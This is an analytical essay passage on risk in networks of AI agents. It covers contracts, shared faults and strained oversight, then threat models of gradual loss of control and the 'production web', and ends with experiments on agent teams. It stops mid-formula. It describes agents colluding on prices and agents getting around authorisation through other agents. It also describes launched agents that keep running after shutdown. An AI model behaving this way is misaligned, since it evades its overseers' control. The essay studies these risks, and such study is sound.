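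The batteries' contract could be combined across the fleet, but it limited the wrong thing. If each battery draws at most 5 kW, the fleet draws at most 500 MW, but that limit doesn't control how fast the demand arrives. Suppose instead that each battery chooses its own random delay of up to 30 minutes. About 3,333 batteries will then start in any given minute, and the number will typically vary by only about 57. An engineer can therefore use the rule for a single battery to predict how fast the whole fleet's demand will arrive.

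Contracts can also depend on each other. Two traffic lights at a crossing might each be guaranteed not to turn green while the other is green, provided the other meets the same guarantee, which looks circular. Logicians avoid the circularity by reasoning one moment at a time. If both lights start red, and each meets its guarantee at the next moment as long as the other has done so until then, neither can be the first to fail. The designer also has to prevent both from turning green at the same instant. This method works for guarantees that something bad will never happen, but it can fail for guarantees that something good will eventually happen. For example, if two people at a door each promise to go through after the other, both can keep their promises without either going through.

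Safe parts can make a safe network, as long as the contracts cover what matters and every assumption holds. For 20 components, an engineer has to write 20 proofs and check that the assumptions match, instead of testing $10^{20}$ states.

### What breaks the contracts

The oversight claim is most plausible for networks where nobody can meet those conditions, and networks of AI agents often have several features that make them hard to meet.

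One problem is that free text can leave out details the receiving system needs. In a hypothetical example from Reid and colleagues, an office chatbot sends a booking agent a sentence asking for a trip to Sydney, without giving the traveller's airport or class of ticket. The booking agent guesses that the traveller is an executive from head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. A form that required both details would have stopped the booking until someone filled them in. Forms can still be misunderstood, because two companies may mean different things by a field called "deadline".

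Learning causes a different difficulty. A proof applies to the component that someone analysed, and an update can make it out of date. An agent with a lasting memory can also change its behaviour without an update. And for an agent that runs on a language model, developers can usually offer only a success rate, not a proof. If 20 agents work in a chain and each does its part correctly 99% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain succeeds about 82% of the time:

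$$0.99^{20} \approx 0.82$$

Unknown outside agents are perhaps the hardest case, because nobody can check assumptions about them. A company may believe it controls its whole customer-service system until a customer connects an AI browser to it. The safest response is to assume nothing about the other agent, but this limits what designers can guarantee. A shop could still guarantee that its agent never refunds more than \$100, but not that the refund goes to the person who bought the goods.

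The contracts may also leave out what matters. Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, argue that agents that each seem aligned when tested alone can drift into collusion. For example, several online sellers might each use an agent to maximise profit. If each agent learns that rivals match its price cuts and often follow its price rises, prices stay high and customers pay too much, even though every agent does its job and none sends a message to another. But "aligned" here means aligned with the seller. An agent that also gave weight to customers' interests might not have raised the price, so the example illustrates the effect of the sellers' goals as much as the effect of networks.

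It can also be hard to tell which assumption failed. In *Agentic Microphysics* (2026), Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues point out that watching a deployed network can reveal a harmful pattern without revealing its cause, which might be the platform, the timing, human intervention or the similarity of the agents. They recommend changing one thing at a time in a controlled network, such as who can see which messages, what each agent remembers or who acts first. That would help engineers learn which assumptions to put in a contract, though they would still have to check that results from a small simulation hold in the real network.

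### Shared faults

Engineers often use several components so that one can catch another's mistakes. This works best if the components fail independently. Suppose three agents vote on an answer and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, at least two of them will be wrong together only 2.8% of the time:

$$3(0.1)^2(0.9) + (0.1)^3 = 0.028$$

If all three agents are copies that make the same mistakes, the vote is wrong 10% of the time, and the extra agents add expense without improving accuracy.

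A *monoculture* is a group of components that share the same model or software, and therefore the same faults. The battery fleet is one. The random delay works only if the batteries choose their delays independently, so a faulty update that gave them all the same delay would bring back the original 500 MW surge.

Buying models from different companies may help less than people expect. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models, which found that when two different models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models that chose wrong answers at random would match only a third of the time.

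A company can check which models its own agents use, but it usually can't see which models its suppliers and customers use. Many of those companies probably buy from the same few developers, so a network can become a monoculture without anyone intending it.

### Four practices under strain

Most organisations keep reasonable control of their staff and suppliers without proving anything about them. They record who did what, decide who may do what, supervise the work and check that people are competent. Reid and colleagues argue that networks of agents strain these four practices, which they call attribution, authorisation, oversight and evaluation.

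**Attribution** means working out which agents, and which people behind them, caused an outcome. Sometimes it fails because the records are incomplete, which better records would fix. A harder problem is diffuse causation, Reid and colleagues' term for harm that results from many reasonable actions, none of them decisive. The battery fleet would produce 100,000 accurate logs, each recording a battery that charged when it should.

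**Authorisation** limits each agent to actions it has permission to take. An agent can get around this limit by asking another agent with the right permission to act for it, which security engineers call the confused deputy problem. For example, a scheduling agent that can't issue refunds might ask the payments agent to issue one, and the payments agent may comply because the request came from inside the company. Checking each agent's permissions wouldn't reveal the problem, because the scheduling agent is allowed to send messages and the payments agent is allowed to issue refunds. Agents that run on language models are especially prone to this, because developers generally don't train the models to check whether an instruction comes from someone with authority.

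Oversight can fail because there is too much to read. Someone who spends two minutes on each approval can handle 240 in an eight-hour day. If 50 agents each ask for 20 approvals that day, the reviewer has 1,000 to deal with and must either make the agents wait or approve most requests unread while remaining formally in charge. Reid and colleagues warn that reviewers under this pressure come to trust the system too much and may gradually lose the skills they need to judge it.

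**Evaluation** establishes whether a system is fit for its purpose. It typically goes wrong when every agent passes its own test but the group still fails. Some group failures develop only over many rounds of interaction, so testers won't find them by asking each agent a list of questions. If other companies own some of the agents, the tester may have to build imitations of them, and the result will depend on how good the imitations are.

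None of these failures shows that control is impossible. Reid and colleagues think a company can remedy most of them if it owns every agent. For instance, it can make sure that shutting down an orchestrator also stops the agents it launched, which might otherwise keep running. When the agents belong to different companies, the remedies require agreements between the owners, and on the open internet there may be nobody to make an agreement with. So how far a network is beyond control depends much more on who owns its parts than on how capable they are.

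### Whether a network can have aims of its own

People often say that a company wants to enter a market or that a country opposes a treaty. If a network of AI systems could have aims in that sense, those aims might differ from those of everyone who built it. This idea is more alarming than loss of control, and the two are easy to confuse.

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) offers a mathematical test for when to treat a group as a collective agent. A group passes if a model of it as one rational, goal-directed agent correctly predicts what it does, including what it would do if circumstances changed. The test doesn't consider whether the group has thoughts or shared intentions.

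The test compares a detailed model of the individuals with a simple model of the group. Let $V$ stand for everything the individuals do and $\tau$ for a rule that summarises it at the level of the group. Let $y$ be a change to the detailed model, such as a change in someone's preferences, and $\omega(y)$ the matching change to the simple model. In simplified notation, the two models agree if

$$P_{\text{detailed}}\big(\tau(V);\,y\big) = P_{\text{simple}}\big(V^*;\,\omega(y)\big)$$

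where $V^*$ is what the simple model predicts. In words, making a change to the individuals and then summarising the result should give the same answer as making the matching change to the group model. If it does, and the group in the simple model acts rationally towards some goal, the group qualifies.

The main example is a common design for learning programs, which has two parts. The critic's goal is to predict accurately how much reward each action will bring. The actor chooses the action with the highest predicted reward. Neither part has the goal of getting reward. Suppose action 0 would bring an average reward of 0.26 and action 1 an average of 0.66. An accurate critic predicts those numbers, and the actor chooses action 1. If the rewards changed so that action 0 became better, the critic's predictions would change and so would the actor's choice. The pair therefore behaves just like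 a single agent whose goal is to get reward.

A group can have an aim that none of its members has. Its members can also share an aim without forming a collective agent. Jørgensen and colleagues describe two players who each get 1 point if both choose 0, 2 points if both choose 1, and nothing if their choices differ. A single agent making both choices would always take the 2 points, but two separate players can get stuck at 1 point because neither gains by switching alone.

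A simulation by Jørgensen and colleagues suggests that the same people can also act more or less like one agent depending on the rule that combines their choices. It had five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much pollution to allow. The researchers then changed some citizens' preferences and tested whether a model that treated each country as a single agent could predict the new pollution levels. When each country adopted its median vote, the model had 88.6% less error than a baseline that always predicted the original levels. When a randomly chosen citizen decided for each country, the model did 9.3% worse than the baseline. The simulation is deliberately simple, and a poor score could partly reflect how hard the random system was to learn.

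Jørgensen and colleagues count a group as a non-trivial agent only if its way of acting changes in at least some circumstances, because a constant goal would fit any behaviour. They prove that a group can't meet this standard if its members' ways of acting never change, under two conditions. The simple model must keep all the information the members respond to, and every change to the simple model must match some change an experimenter could make to the detailed one.

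The batteries appear to fit those conditions. Each one follows a fixed rule and would keep charging at low prices even if doing so became harmful. The fleet can therefore put 500 MW on the grid without having any aim. The actor and critic, by contrast, have a joint aim, but they may run on a single laptop that its owner can shut down.

The difference matters for anyone trying to regain control. If an engineer adds a delay to the battery rule, the batteries will respond later, without working around the delay. If a network does act like an agent with a goal, blocking one route may lead it to take another, as the actor does when the rewards change. An engineer could in principle use the test to find out which kind of network they have. So far, Jørgensen and colleagues have applied it only to small mathematical examples and simulations. They suggest that others could use it on groups of language-model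 agents, but the test describes groups that have settled into stable behaviour, and agents that are still learning from each other may not have done so.

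## The dispute over gradual deployment and new kinds of risk

Few people would approve a network they knew nobody could control. But if the network grows one device at a time, nobody may ever have to decide whether to approve it as a whole.

Take an invented hospital where ten clerks process 1,200 prescriptions a day.

1. The hospital buys a program that checks prescriptions for dangerous combinations of drugs. The pharmacists test it for three months and approve it. Over the next few years other departments test and approve a robot that fills pill boxes, software that orders stock and a system that plans the use of beds.
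2. Someone connects them. The checking program sends prescriptions straight to the robot, and the robot's stock counts trigger new orders. Each connection saves time and seems too minor for a fresh review, since the systems at both ends have already passed one.
3. The clerks have less to do. As they leave, the hospital keeps only two posts. The paper forms run out, and the remaining staff forget how the old procedure worked.
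4. A fault appears, and a manager considers switching everything off. In the first year that would have meant some overtime. Now two clerks can process 240 prescriptions by hand, so another 960 would pile up every day.

Each approval was reasonable at the time, but nobody has assessed the network as a whole. Although the off switch still works, using it would now do more harm than most faults would.

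This hospital could still recover because it has a single management, which could keep a few more clerks and have staff practise working by hand one afternoon a month. Several writers think something similar could happen to whole societies, where nobody is in a position to order such practice.

### Weakened defences

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two ways in which AI could permanently ruin civilisation. A *decisive* risk is a sudden catastrophe, such as a superintelligent machine that overpowers humanity. An *accumulative* risk builds up through smaller disruptions that each weaken society's ability to recover, until a further shock causes a collapse that can't be reversed.

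Her example is set in 2040, when refrigerators, mirrors and city services all exchange data. Criminals break into household devices to steal identities. They also hijack large numbers of devices to form botnets, which they use to attack power grids and communication networks. Fake videos destroy trust in the news, governments spy on their citizens, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then a cyberattack blacks out parts of three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments, too busy with their own crises to help each other, drift into war.

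In the story, the blackout is fatal because society has already lost its trust, savings and spare capacity. A healthier society might have survived it. But the scenario only weakly supports the strict oversight claim, because it relies on criminals taking over devices such as refrigerators, which are then no longer under their owners' control.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and points to COVID-19 as a local crisis that quickly became global. The pandemic shows how fast disruption can spread, but most economies recovered from it, so it is much weaker evidence on whether a collapse would be permanent.

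Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, explains in more detail how one harm could make another worse. A polycrisis is a set of crises that together do more harm than they would separately. This can happen, for example, when the crises use up the same capacity to respond. Suppose a national cybersecurity team can deal with 10 serious incidents a day, and that attacks on hospitals and attacks on power companies each cause seven. The team could handle either kind alone, but together they cause 14 incidents a day, so four go unresolved each day and the backlog reaches 120 after 30 days.

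Bales describes other ways for a society to lose its ability to respond. Inequality may cause unrest that weakens the government, and disinformation may stop people from agreeing on what the problem is. Rich people may also have little reason to act, because the closure of a public hospital matters less to someone who can afford a private one.

The paper deliberately focuses on bad outcomes, so it makes a polycrisis easier to imagine but does not show that one is likely. It sets aside the possibility that AI will improve cyber defence more than it helps attackers, and says in a footnote that dramatic accidents might lead to careful regulation.

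### Replacing the people

Gradual harm might not involve a crisis. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well mainly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Votes and boycotts also matter, partly because of this dependence. Governments that live on oil revenue need less from their citizens and can more easily ignore them. If AI did most of the work, every government could be in the same position.

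Competition would drive the change, because firms that kept people in charge of decisions would lose business to firms that didn't. Attempts to protect people in one part of society could also weaken them in another. For example, if a government taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, people would keep their spending power but would depend on the government for it.

This account fits the oversight claim better than Kasirzadeh's does, because Kulveit and colleagues say the drift could happen while each AI system does what its user asked, without anyone losing control of a component.

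In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell (2023) describe a similar process in a story about a "production web". Companies adopt software that first helps managers and then replaces them. Within a few years, software and robots can do almost any job. The fastest companies prefer to trade with each other, because waiting for a human slows them down. Eventually automated firms in construction, utilities, freight and manufacturing supply everything the others need and no longer depend on human workers. People enjoy cheap goods for years. By the time they realise that the firms are using up farmland and drinking water, they rely on the firms too heavily to shut them down.

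Critch had already told versions of this story in a 2021 post, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. Software replaces managers first in one version and engineers first in another, but both end the same way. He compares this to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one gets distracted, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. In the same way, switching off one automated company might only pass its customers to a competitor. Critch thinks making each system safe is valuable but may not be enough without also reducing the pressure to compete.

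How strong that pressure would be depends on what human supervision costs. Suppose two firms start at the same size and grow in proportion to the share of income they reinvest. The first reinvests 99%. The second spends more on supervision and reinvests 95%. By the time the first firm has grown by a factor of $G$, the second has grown by

$$G^{0.95/0.99}$$

When the first firm is 10,000 times its original size, the second has grown about 6,900-fold and is still very large. But if waiting for human approval halved the second firm's growth rate, that firm would have grown only 100-fold and would be 1% of its rival's size. The production web is therefore much more plausible if supervision acts as a delay than if it acts as a small tax.

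The story also needs an explanation of why owners and governments would let this happen. Software that really served a company's shareholders would presumably warn them if the company's plans were going to kill them, and governments have closed companies over much less serious dangers. Perhaps each step would be too small to provoke a response. Or the software might serve its owners less well than they believed, but then the components were never fully under control, and the disaster would be partly due to faulty components.

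### Which accounts need general capability

The hospital example involves no system more sophisticated than a program that orders stock. Kasirzadeh's and Bales's arguments don't require AGI either, but they aren't limited to simple devices. Kasirzadeh's 2040 scenario includes capable AI agents, and Bales assumes that AI will equal or exceed people at many tasks.

Gradual disempowerment requires general capability, because machines have to replace people in almost every role. Kulveit and colleagues point out that earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving and arithmetic, and left people free to move into other work. The production web also requires general capability, but in both scenarios that capability could be spread across many systems. A collection of specialised services could replace the workforce if together they had general capability, but a network of thermostats and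 door locks would not replace judges, nurses or novelists.

If the capability claim were false and nobody built an AGI another way, gradual disempowerment and the production web couldn't happen in full, but accumulative risk and polycrisis still could.

### The case for deploying gradually

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take the opposite view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the world about as much as electricity did, and about as slowly. Inventing a technology can be quick, but using it well takes longer. Factory owners needed decades to benefit fully from electric motors because they had to redesign their buildings and their workers' jobs.

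Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, which gives people time to find faults. For example, companies tested self-driving cars for years with a person behind the wheel, and extended them to harder conditions as they became more reliable. A company that did badly could lose its permission to operate. California suspended the permits of Cruise, a General Motors company, in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian along the road.

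In this view, people can control an AI system without understanding everything it does. They can limit its permissions, monitor and audit it, and keep a way to stop it, as they do with other dangerous machines. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this kind of supervision to become a large part of human work. They also want governments to invest in resilience, the ability to absorb failures that nobody predicted.

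They think that the inequality, job losses and mass surveillance that gradual deployment could bring deserve more attention than a machine takeover, which brings them closer to Kasirzadeh than their title suggests. They and Kasirzadeh disagree mainly about whether those harms would weaken society until it collapsed, or whether people would adapt to them as they adapted to the harms of industrialisation.

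Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that the accounts by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes harm grow but leave out feedback that would hold it back, such as organised opposition.

A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose the number of dangerous faults in a society's networks would grow by 20% a year if nobody did anything, and people fix a fraction $c$ of them each year. If there are $N_0$ faults at the start, the number after $t$ years is

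$$N_t = N_0\,[1.2(1-c)]^t$$

Over ten years, the number of faults falls to about 17% of its original level if people fix 30% of them each year, but more than doubles if they fix 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument suggests that $c$, the share fixed each year, will rise as organisations gain experience. Kasirzadeh and Bales worry that it will fall, because people who are dealing with one crisis have less time to prevent the next.

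Jedlička overstates how much the earlier accounts leave out. Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people wouldn't notice and stop the process. They answer that companies could use their growing wealth to influence politics, and that governments could use AI to prevent protests. But Jedlička is right that they give resistance little chance of success, and it has succeeded many times in history.

However, social resistance could interrupt a slow decline and still do a lot of damage. Jedlička expects that fear of a powerful technology could cause serious conflict before the technology arrives, much as a rumour can cause a run on a healthy bank.

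### Whether networks are easier to govern

Tomašev and colleagues suggest that overseers could regulate visible transactions between agents, which is a different reason for optimism. If one agent plans a purchase, a second checks the budget and a third sends the payment, an overseer can record, limit or block the requests that pass between them. Drexler argued that engineers can control a system made from opaque parts if they decide what information each part receives and what it may do, and compare answers from parts that different teams developed.

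This works well when harm has to pass through a message. For example, a filter between the two office agents described earlier could stop a customer record from reaching the agent that can send email. A single model with both abilities would have no equivalent place for a filter.

But components can also affect each other without exchanging messages. The home batteries reacted only to the price of electricity, and the sellers' agents kept prices high by watching each other's prices. In both cases, a log of messages would be empty. An overseer would also need to watch prices and demand, and know which changes were suspicious.

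Visibility is of little use to regulators who lack the authority to act on it. In one version of the production web story in Critch's 2021 post, regulators make automated companies report what they spend and how it benefits society. Some countries then loosen their rules to attract those companies, and stricter countries have to follow or fall behind, so regulators can do little about what they see. The story is fictional, but tax havens create a similar incentive for countries to loosen their rules.

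The argument is therefore strongest for a network inside one company or one well-run marketplace, and weaker for a network that grew gradually across many owners, because nobody designed its exchanges to be visible.

### When small failures teach

Much of the dispute depends on whether small failures give people enough warning to prevent large ones. They often do in aviation, because people notice a crash, the aircraft carries recorders, independent investigators publish the cause, and regulators can ground every aircraft of the same type.

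Other failures are easier to miss. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss a tool from Epic, a medical software company, that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Outside researchers found that it missed about two-thirds of cases at the hospital they studied and gave doctors many false alarms. This partly supports the case for gradual deployment, since the researchers found and clearly described the fault. But they published their results in 2021, when hundreds of hospitals already used the tool. A patient whose sepsis it had missed looked much like any other patient who had suddenly become ill, so individual failures didn't reveal the pattern.

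Networks can hide failures in another way. Gradient Institute's *scaling sameness* points out that when agents share a weakness, their mistakes can look like agreement. If three copies of a model approve a fraudulent invoice, the operator sees three approvals and no warning.

Failures may also stay small until a network becomes dense. Suppose each failed device causes $R$ others to fail, on average. Those failures cause $R^2$ more, and so on. If $R$ is below 1, the average total is

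$$1+R+R^2+\cdots=\frac{1}{1-R}$$

Suppose each connection has a 5% chance of passing on a failure. With 10 connections per device, $R$ is 0.5 and an average incident involves two devices. With 18, $R$ is 0.9 and an average incident involves ten. With 20, $R$ reaches 1 and the formula no longer gives a limit, so one failure could spread through much of a large network. Real failures are less regular, but the calculation shows how years of minor incidents can precede a much larger one.

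An engineer who recorded how many further failures each failure caused could see $R$ rising towards 1 and remove some connections in time. This is feasible when one company owns the devices. When a failure spreads from one company's devices to another's, each company may record only its own part, and neither may want to publish it.

The comparison with electricity is least reassuring about connections between AI systems, because slow adoption of the individual systems doesn't guarantee that the connections will grow slowly too. Companies may take years to adopt AI in important jobs, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, but two companies that already use agents might connect them in an afternoon through a shared protocol.

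A harmful change can have good effects at first. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model in which wages rise during the first part of automation, then collapse before machines can do every task. A government that relied on wages to warn it would be reassured for most of that time. They suggest tracking more direct measures of human influence, such as the share of major company decisions that AI systems make.

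Small failures are therefore most useful when someone can notice them, trace their causes and change the network before it grows much further. Gradual deployment gives people time to do this but doesn't make anyone responsible for it.

### Three tests for a new kind of risk

People who disagree about whether networks create a new kind of risk often mean different things by "new". A demanding but usable standard has three tests:

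1. The network can do harm that no component can do alone.
2. Tests of the components don't predict that harm.
3. No single party can stop it.

The third test is about the whole harm, not one component's share of it. The table applies the tests to several of the cases discussed so far.

| Case | Harm beyond any component | Component tests miss it | No single party can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery fleet with one manufacturer | Yes | Yes | No, the manufacturer can change the charging rule |
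| Battery fleet with forty manufacturers | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless a regulator can set a rule for all of them |
| Kasirzadeh's 2040 scenario | Yes | Partly, since security tests could find weak devices | Yes |
| The production web of Critch and Russell | Yes | Mostly, if each system serves its owner | Probably, though a powerful government might act early |
| Disempowerment in Kulveit and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes |

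The last three rows describe hypothetical scenarios, so passing the tests shows what kind of risk they would be, not how likely they are. The two battery rows differ only in who has authority over the devices.

Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, describe how a computer virus with some narrow AI could cause a catastrophe without general capability or a network that behaves strangely. The virus would write convincing emails and adapt itself to many kinds of hardware. It couldn't improve itself, but it might be superhuman at finding security holes. If it reached billions of robots, or a few nuclear control systems, it could kill a very large number of people.

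The virus scenario passes the first test if the damage depends on many machines at once, but not if one weapons system would be enough. It may not pass the second, because the virus exploits weaknesses in individual devices that careful testing might find. Turchin and Denkenberger think that most accidents have one main contributor and that prevention should focus on it. They make an exception for harms that arise between many agents, such as arms races, where they say that regulating any one agent won't work. Their classification therefore includes both ordinary component failures and risks that pass all three tests.

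Hammond, Chan and colleagues make a broader case for treating networks separately in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025). They describe three ways for groups of agents to fail. Agents with the same goal may not coordinate, agents with different goals may fight, and agents that people want to compete may cooperate instead. They then list seven factors that make such failures more likely:

- **Information asymmetries:** some agents know things that others don't, which can lead to mistakes or deception.
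- **Network effects:** a small change in one agent or connection can have a large effect elsewhere.
- **Selection pressures:** competition can favour agents with harmful habits.
- **Destabilising dynamics:** agents that react to each other can set off cycles or sudden swings.
- **Commitment and trust:** agents may miss a deal that would help everyone because they can't rely on each other's promises.
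- **Emergent agency:** a group may develop goals or abilities that its members lack.
- **Multi-agent security:** attackers can exploit the connections between agents, or spread an attack across several agents so that each part looks harmless.

Most of these factors help explain why a network could pass the first two tests. They matter less for the third, because one company could own every agent in a group that had all seven problems. The list also applies outside AI, since human traders face information asymmetries and rival countries struggle to trust each other's promises. Hammond and colleagues focus mainly on what happens when fast, capable and easily copied agents face the same problems.

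The *International AI Safety Report 2026* focuses on general-purpose AI, so a network of simple household devices is mostly outside its scope. It warns that evaluations before release don't reliably predict how a system will behave in real use. This warning resembles the second test but applies even to a single system. The report defines loss of control as one or more systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it, which comes close to the third test. It says experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is.

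*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), another classification, gives gradual loss of control its own category and describes it as unintentional, involving many agents and lacking any single defining event. Much of the prevention would then have to happen after developers had built the systems, through decisions about where to use AI and how to support people who lose their jobs. The classification helps organise the problem, but it draws on a scenario of gradual disempowerment, so it isn't separate evidence that the scenario will happen.

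Much of this looks familiar to engineers and sociologists who study accidents. Perrow and Leveson described failures of whole systems long before anyone connected AI agents. Critch and Russell cite the 2010 "flash crash", when trading programs from many firms briefly caused US share prices to plunge, as a case where no one in particular was responsible. The crash passes the first two tests, although people intervened afterwards and reversed the damage. A risk can therefore differ from those of a single device and still have historical precedents.

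AI agents change some of the conditions, however. In older networks, engineers usually had to build each connection, so somebody had at least one chance to ask whether it was safe. An agent that can search a directory and interpret a plain-English request can find a new partner on its own. Power grids also have operators who watch the whole system and can order a power station to reduce its output. A network of agents belonging to thousands of companies has no such operator unless those companies or their governments appoint one.

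## Experiments on what connected systems can do

If connecting AI systems adds capability, a team of agents should succeed at tasks that a single agent fails with the same tools and computing budget. In earlier comparisons, the team often had different prompts or tools, or more computing, which made it hard to tell whether teamwork caused the result.

### One agent against a team

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tried to hold everything else constant. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, with the same prompts and tools throughout. They also matched the budget of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, at an average of 4,800 per attempt. Apart from the model, only the arrangement of the agents changed:

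- **Single:** one agent does everything.
- **Independent:** several agents work separately, and a program joins their answers without comparing them.
- **Centralised:** an orchestrator hands out the work and checks what comes back.
- **Decentralised:** the agents debate for several rounds.
- **Hybrid:** an orchestrator is in charge, but the agents can also talk to each other.

This would have made 270 combinations, but one model became unavailable before the last two benchmarks, which left 260. The table shows single agents' average success rate on each benchmark, and the highest and lowest changes that Kim and colleagues report for teams.

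| Benchmark | Single agent | Highest team change | Lowest team change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% (centralised) | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% (decentralised) | −35% (independent) |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% (decentralised) | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% (independent) | −19.2% (centralised) |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% (independent) |
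| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% (independent) |

In financial analysis, centralised teams raised the success rate from a single agent's 34.9% to 63.1%. In planning, independent teams lowered it from a single agent's 56.8% to 17.0%. Across all the benchmarks and team arrangements, the average change was −0.3% relative to the single agent's score.

Agents working together did well at financial analysis because the work splits into parts that don't depend on each other. One agent can read the news and regulatory announcements while another goes through the company's filings and a third looks at its operations. A single agent has to do these one after another, and in Kim and colleagues' example its research was shallower and narrower.

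The planning tasks involve making objects in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, put the blocks in the grid and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory check to another and the crafting to a third, although every agent could already see the inventory. Only the third agent did anything useful, and the messages between them used up tokens.

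The budget explains why this did so much harm. Single agents took about 7 turns per task and centralised teams about 28. If both spend 4,800 tokens, the single agent has roughly 670 per turn and the team has roughly 170. Larger teams have even fewer tokens per turn, because in the formula that Kim and colleagues fitted, doubling the number of agents roughly triples the number of turns.

These losses are partly a result of the experiment's rules, since a company willing to spend more for a better answer could give its team a bigger budget. The budgets may also have been matched less closely than it sounds. Kim and colleagues report that single agents achieved about three times as many successes per 1,000 tokens as centralised teams, although the two had almost the same average success rate. These results can't both be true if single agents and teams used equal numbers of tokens.

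### When one agent is already good enough

Teams tended to do worse than a single agent on tasks where the single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. A team has less room to improve on an agent that succeeds at 80% of its tasks than on one that succeeds at 30%, but coordination adds overhead in both cases.

The 45% comes from a statistical model that Kim and colleagues fitted to all 260 results. Leaving out its other terms, the benefit of adding agents is proportional to

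$$0.040 - 0.236\,P$$

where $P$ is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations above or below the average. The benefit reaches zero at $P \approx 0.17$, which converts to a success rate of about 45%.

This threshold is imprecise because the margin of error around 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so the true crossing point could be well above or below 45%. The table also has exceptions. Debating teams did slightly better at office tasks even though single agents were well over the threshold, and centralised teams did much worse at command-line tasks even though single agents were under it.

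The 260 results also come from only six benchmarks, so they are not all independent. When Kim and colleagues allowed for this, they reclassified the term behind the threshold as a "directional pattern" rather than a confirmed effect. They still call the ceiling their best-supported finding, because a single agent's success rate continued to predict the results. But it would also predict them if tasks that are easy for one agent were also easy for a team.

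The full model explains about 37% of the variance in results that weren't used to fit it, so most of the variation is due to chance or to factors the model leaves out. It is better at ranking, and picked the best arrangement for 87% of the combinations held back for testing. However, the data used to fit it included other results from the same benchmarks, and it predicted success rates poorly on an entirely new one.

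If the ceiling is real, it counts against the patchwork hypothesis, because as single agents improve, they will pass the threshold on more tasks and teams will have less to add. The models in the study, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025 or earlier.

### How mistakes spread in a team

Kim and colleagues also report that errors were amplified 17.2 times in independent teams and 4.4 times in centralised ones. This sounds as if independent teams gave 17 times as many wrong answers, but the figures estimate how much extra work came from failures of coordination, based on logs of what the agents did. Single agents failed at 53.4% of tasks on average, independent teams at 63.0% and centralised teams at 53.7%. By that measure, working independently increased failures by a factor of

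$$\frac{63.0}{53.4} \approx 1.18$$

and centralised teams failed about as often as single agents. The amplification figures also didn't significantly predict success once the statistical model included the other measurements.

It is still plausible that an orchestrator helps by catching agents' errors. Suppose one agent misreads a company's debt as \$40 million when it is \$400 million. In an independent team, the wrong figure goes into the report. An orchestrator may notice that another agent found \$400 million and ask them to check. Centralised teams left out necessary information in 8.3% of cases, compared with 15.8% to 25.2% for the baseline. But checking can also cause new mistakes, such as two agents doing the same job because they misunderstood a message. These coordination failures occurred in 1.8% of cases in centralised teams and 12.4% in hybrid teams, which had the most complicated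 rules.

The error categories build on earlier work by Cemri and colleagues, who identified 14 ways for agent teams to fail in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). They fall into three groups:

- **Specification:** the instructions or roles are poor, or an agent doesn't follow them. For example, an agent told to review a budget rewrites it.
- **Misalignment between agents:** they work at cross purposes. One agent may know that a supplier has closed but not tell the agent placing the order.
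- **Verification:** nobody checks the result properly. A reviewer may confirm that a program runs without noticing that it gives the wrong answer.

Human teams fail in all of these ways too. Narrow devices would avoid some of them, since a door lock can't do the thermostat's job, but they would be worse at detecting that something had gone wrong.

### A million steps without a mistake

Even a very reliable system will almost certainly fail at a long enough task. The earlier chain of 20 agents, each right 99% of the time, succeeded about 82% of the time. At the same accuracy per step, the success rate falls to about 37% with 100 steps and about 0.004% with 1,000.

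Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tested a way around this on the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. There are three pegs, and $D$ discs require at least $2^D-1$ moves. In earlier tests, leading models usually managed five or six discs and then failed almost completely. Twenty discs take

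$$2^{20}-1 = 1{,}048{,}575$$

moves. A model that gets 99.9% of its moves right would complete them all with a probability of about $10^{-456}$. To have a 90% chance, it could make only about one mistake in ten million moves.

Their system had no such model. It used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from OpenAI, in the following way:

1. Each agent makes a single move. It receives the strategy, the current position of the discs and the previous move, and returns its own move and the new position.
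2. Several agents answer the same question. The system accepts the first answer that is three votes ahead of every other.
3. The system throws away any answer that is too long or in the wrong format, because those are signs that the model has become confused, and asks again.

Suppose each answer is right with probability $p$, the right answer competes with a single wrong one, and the winner needs a lead of $k$ votes. The right answer wins with probability

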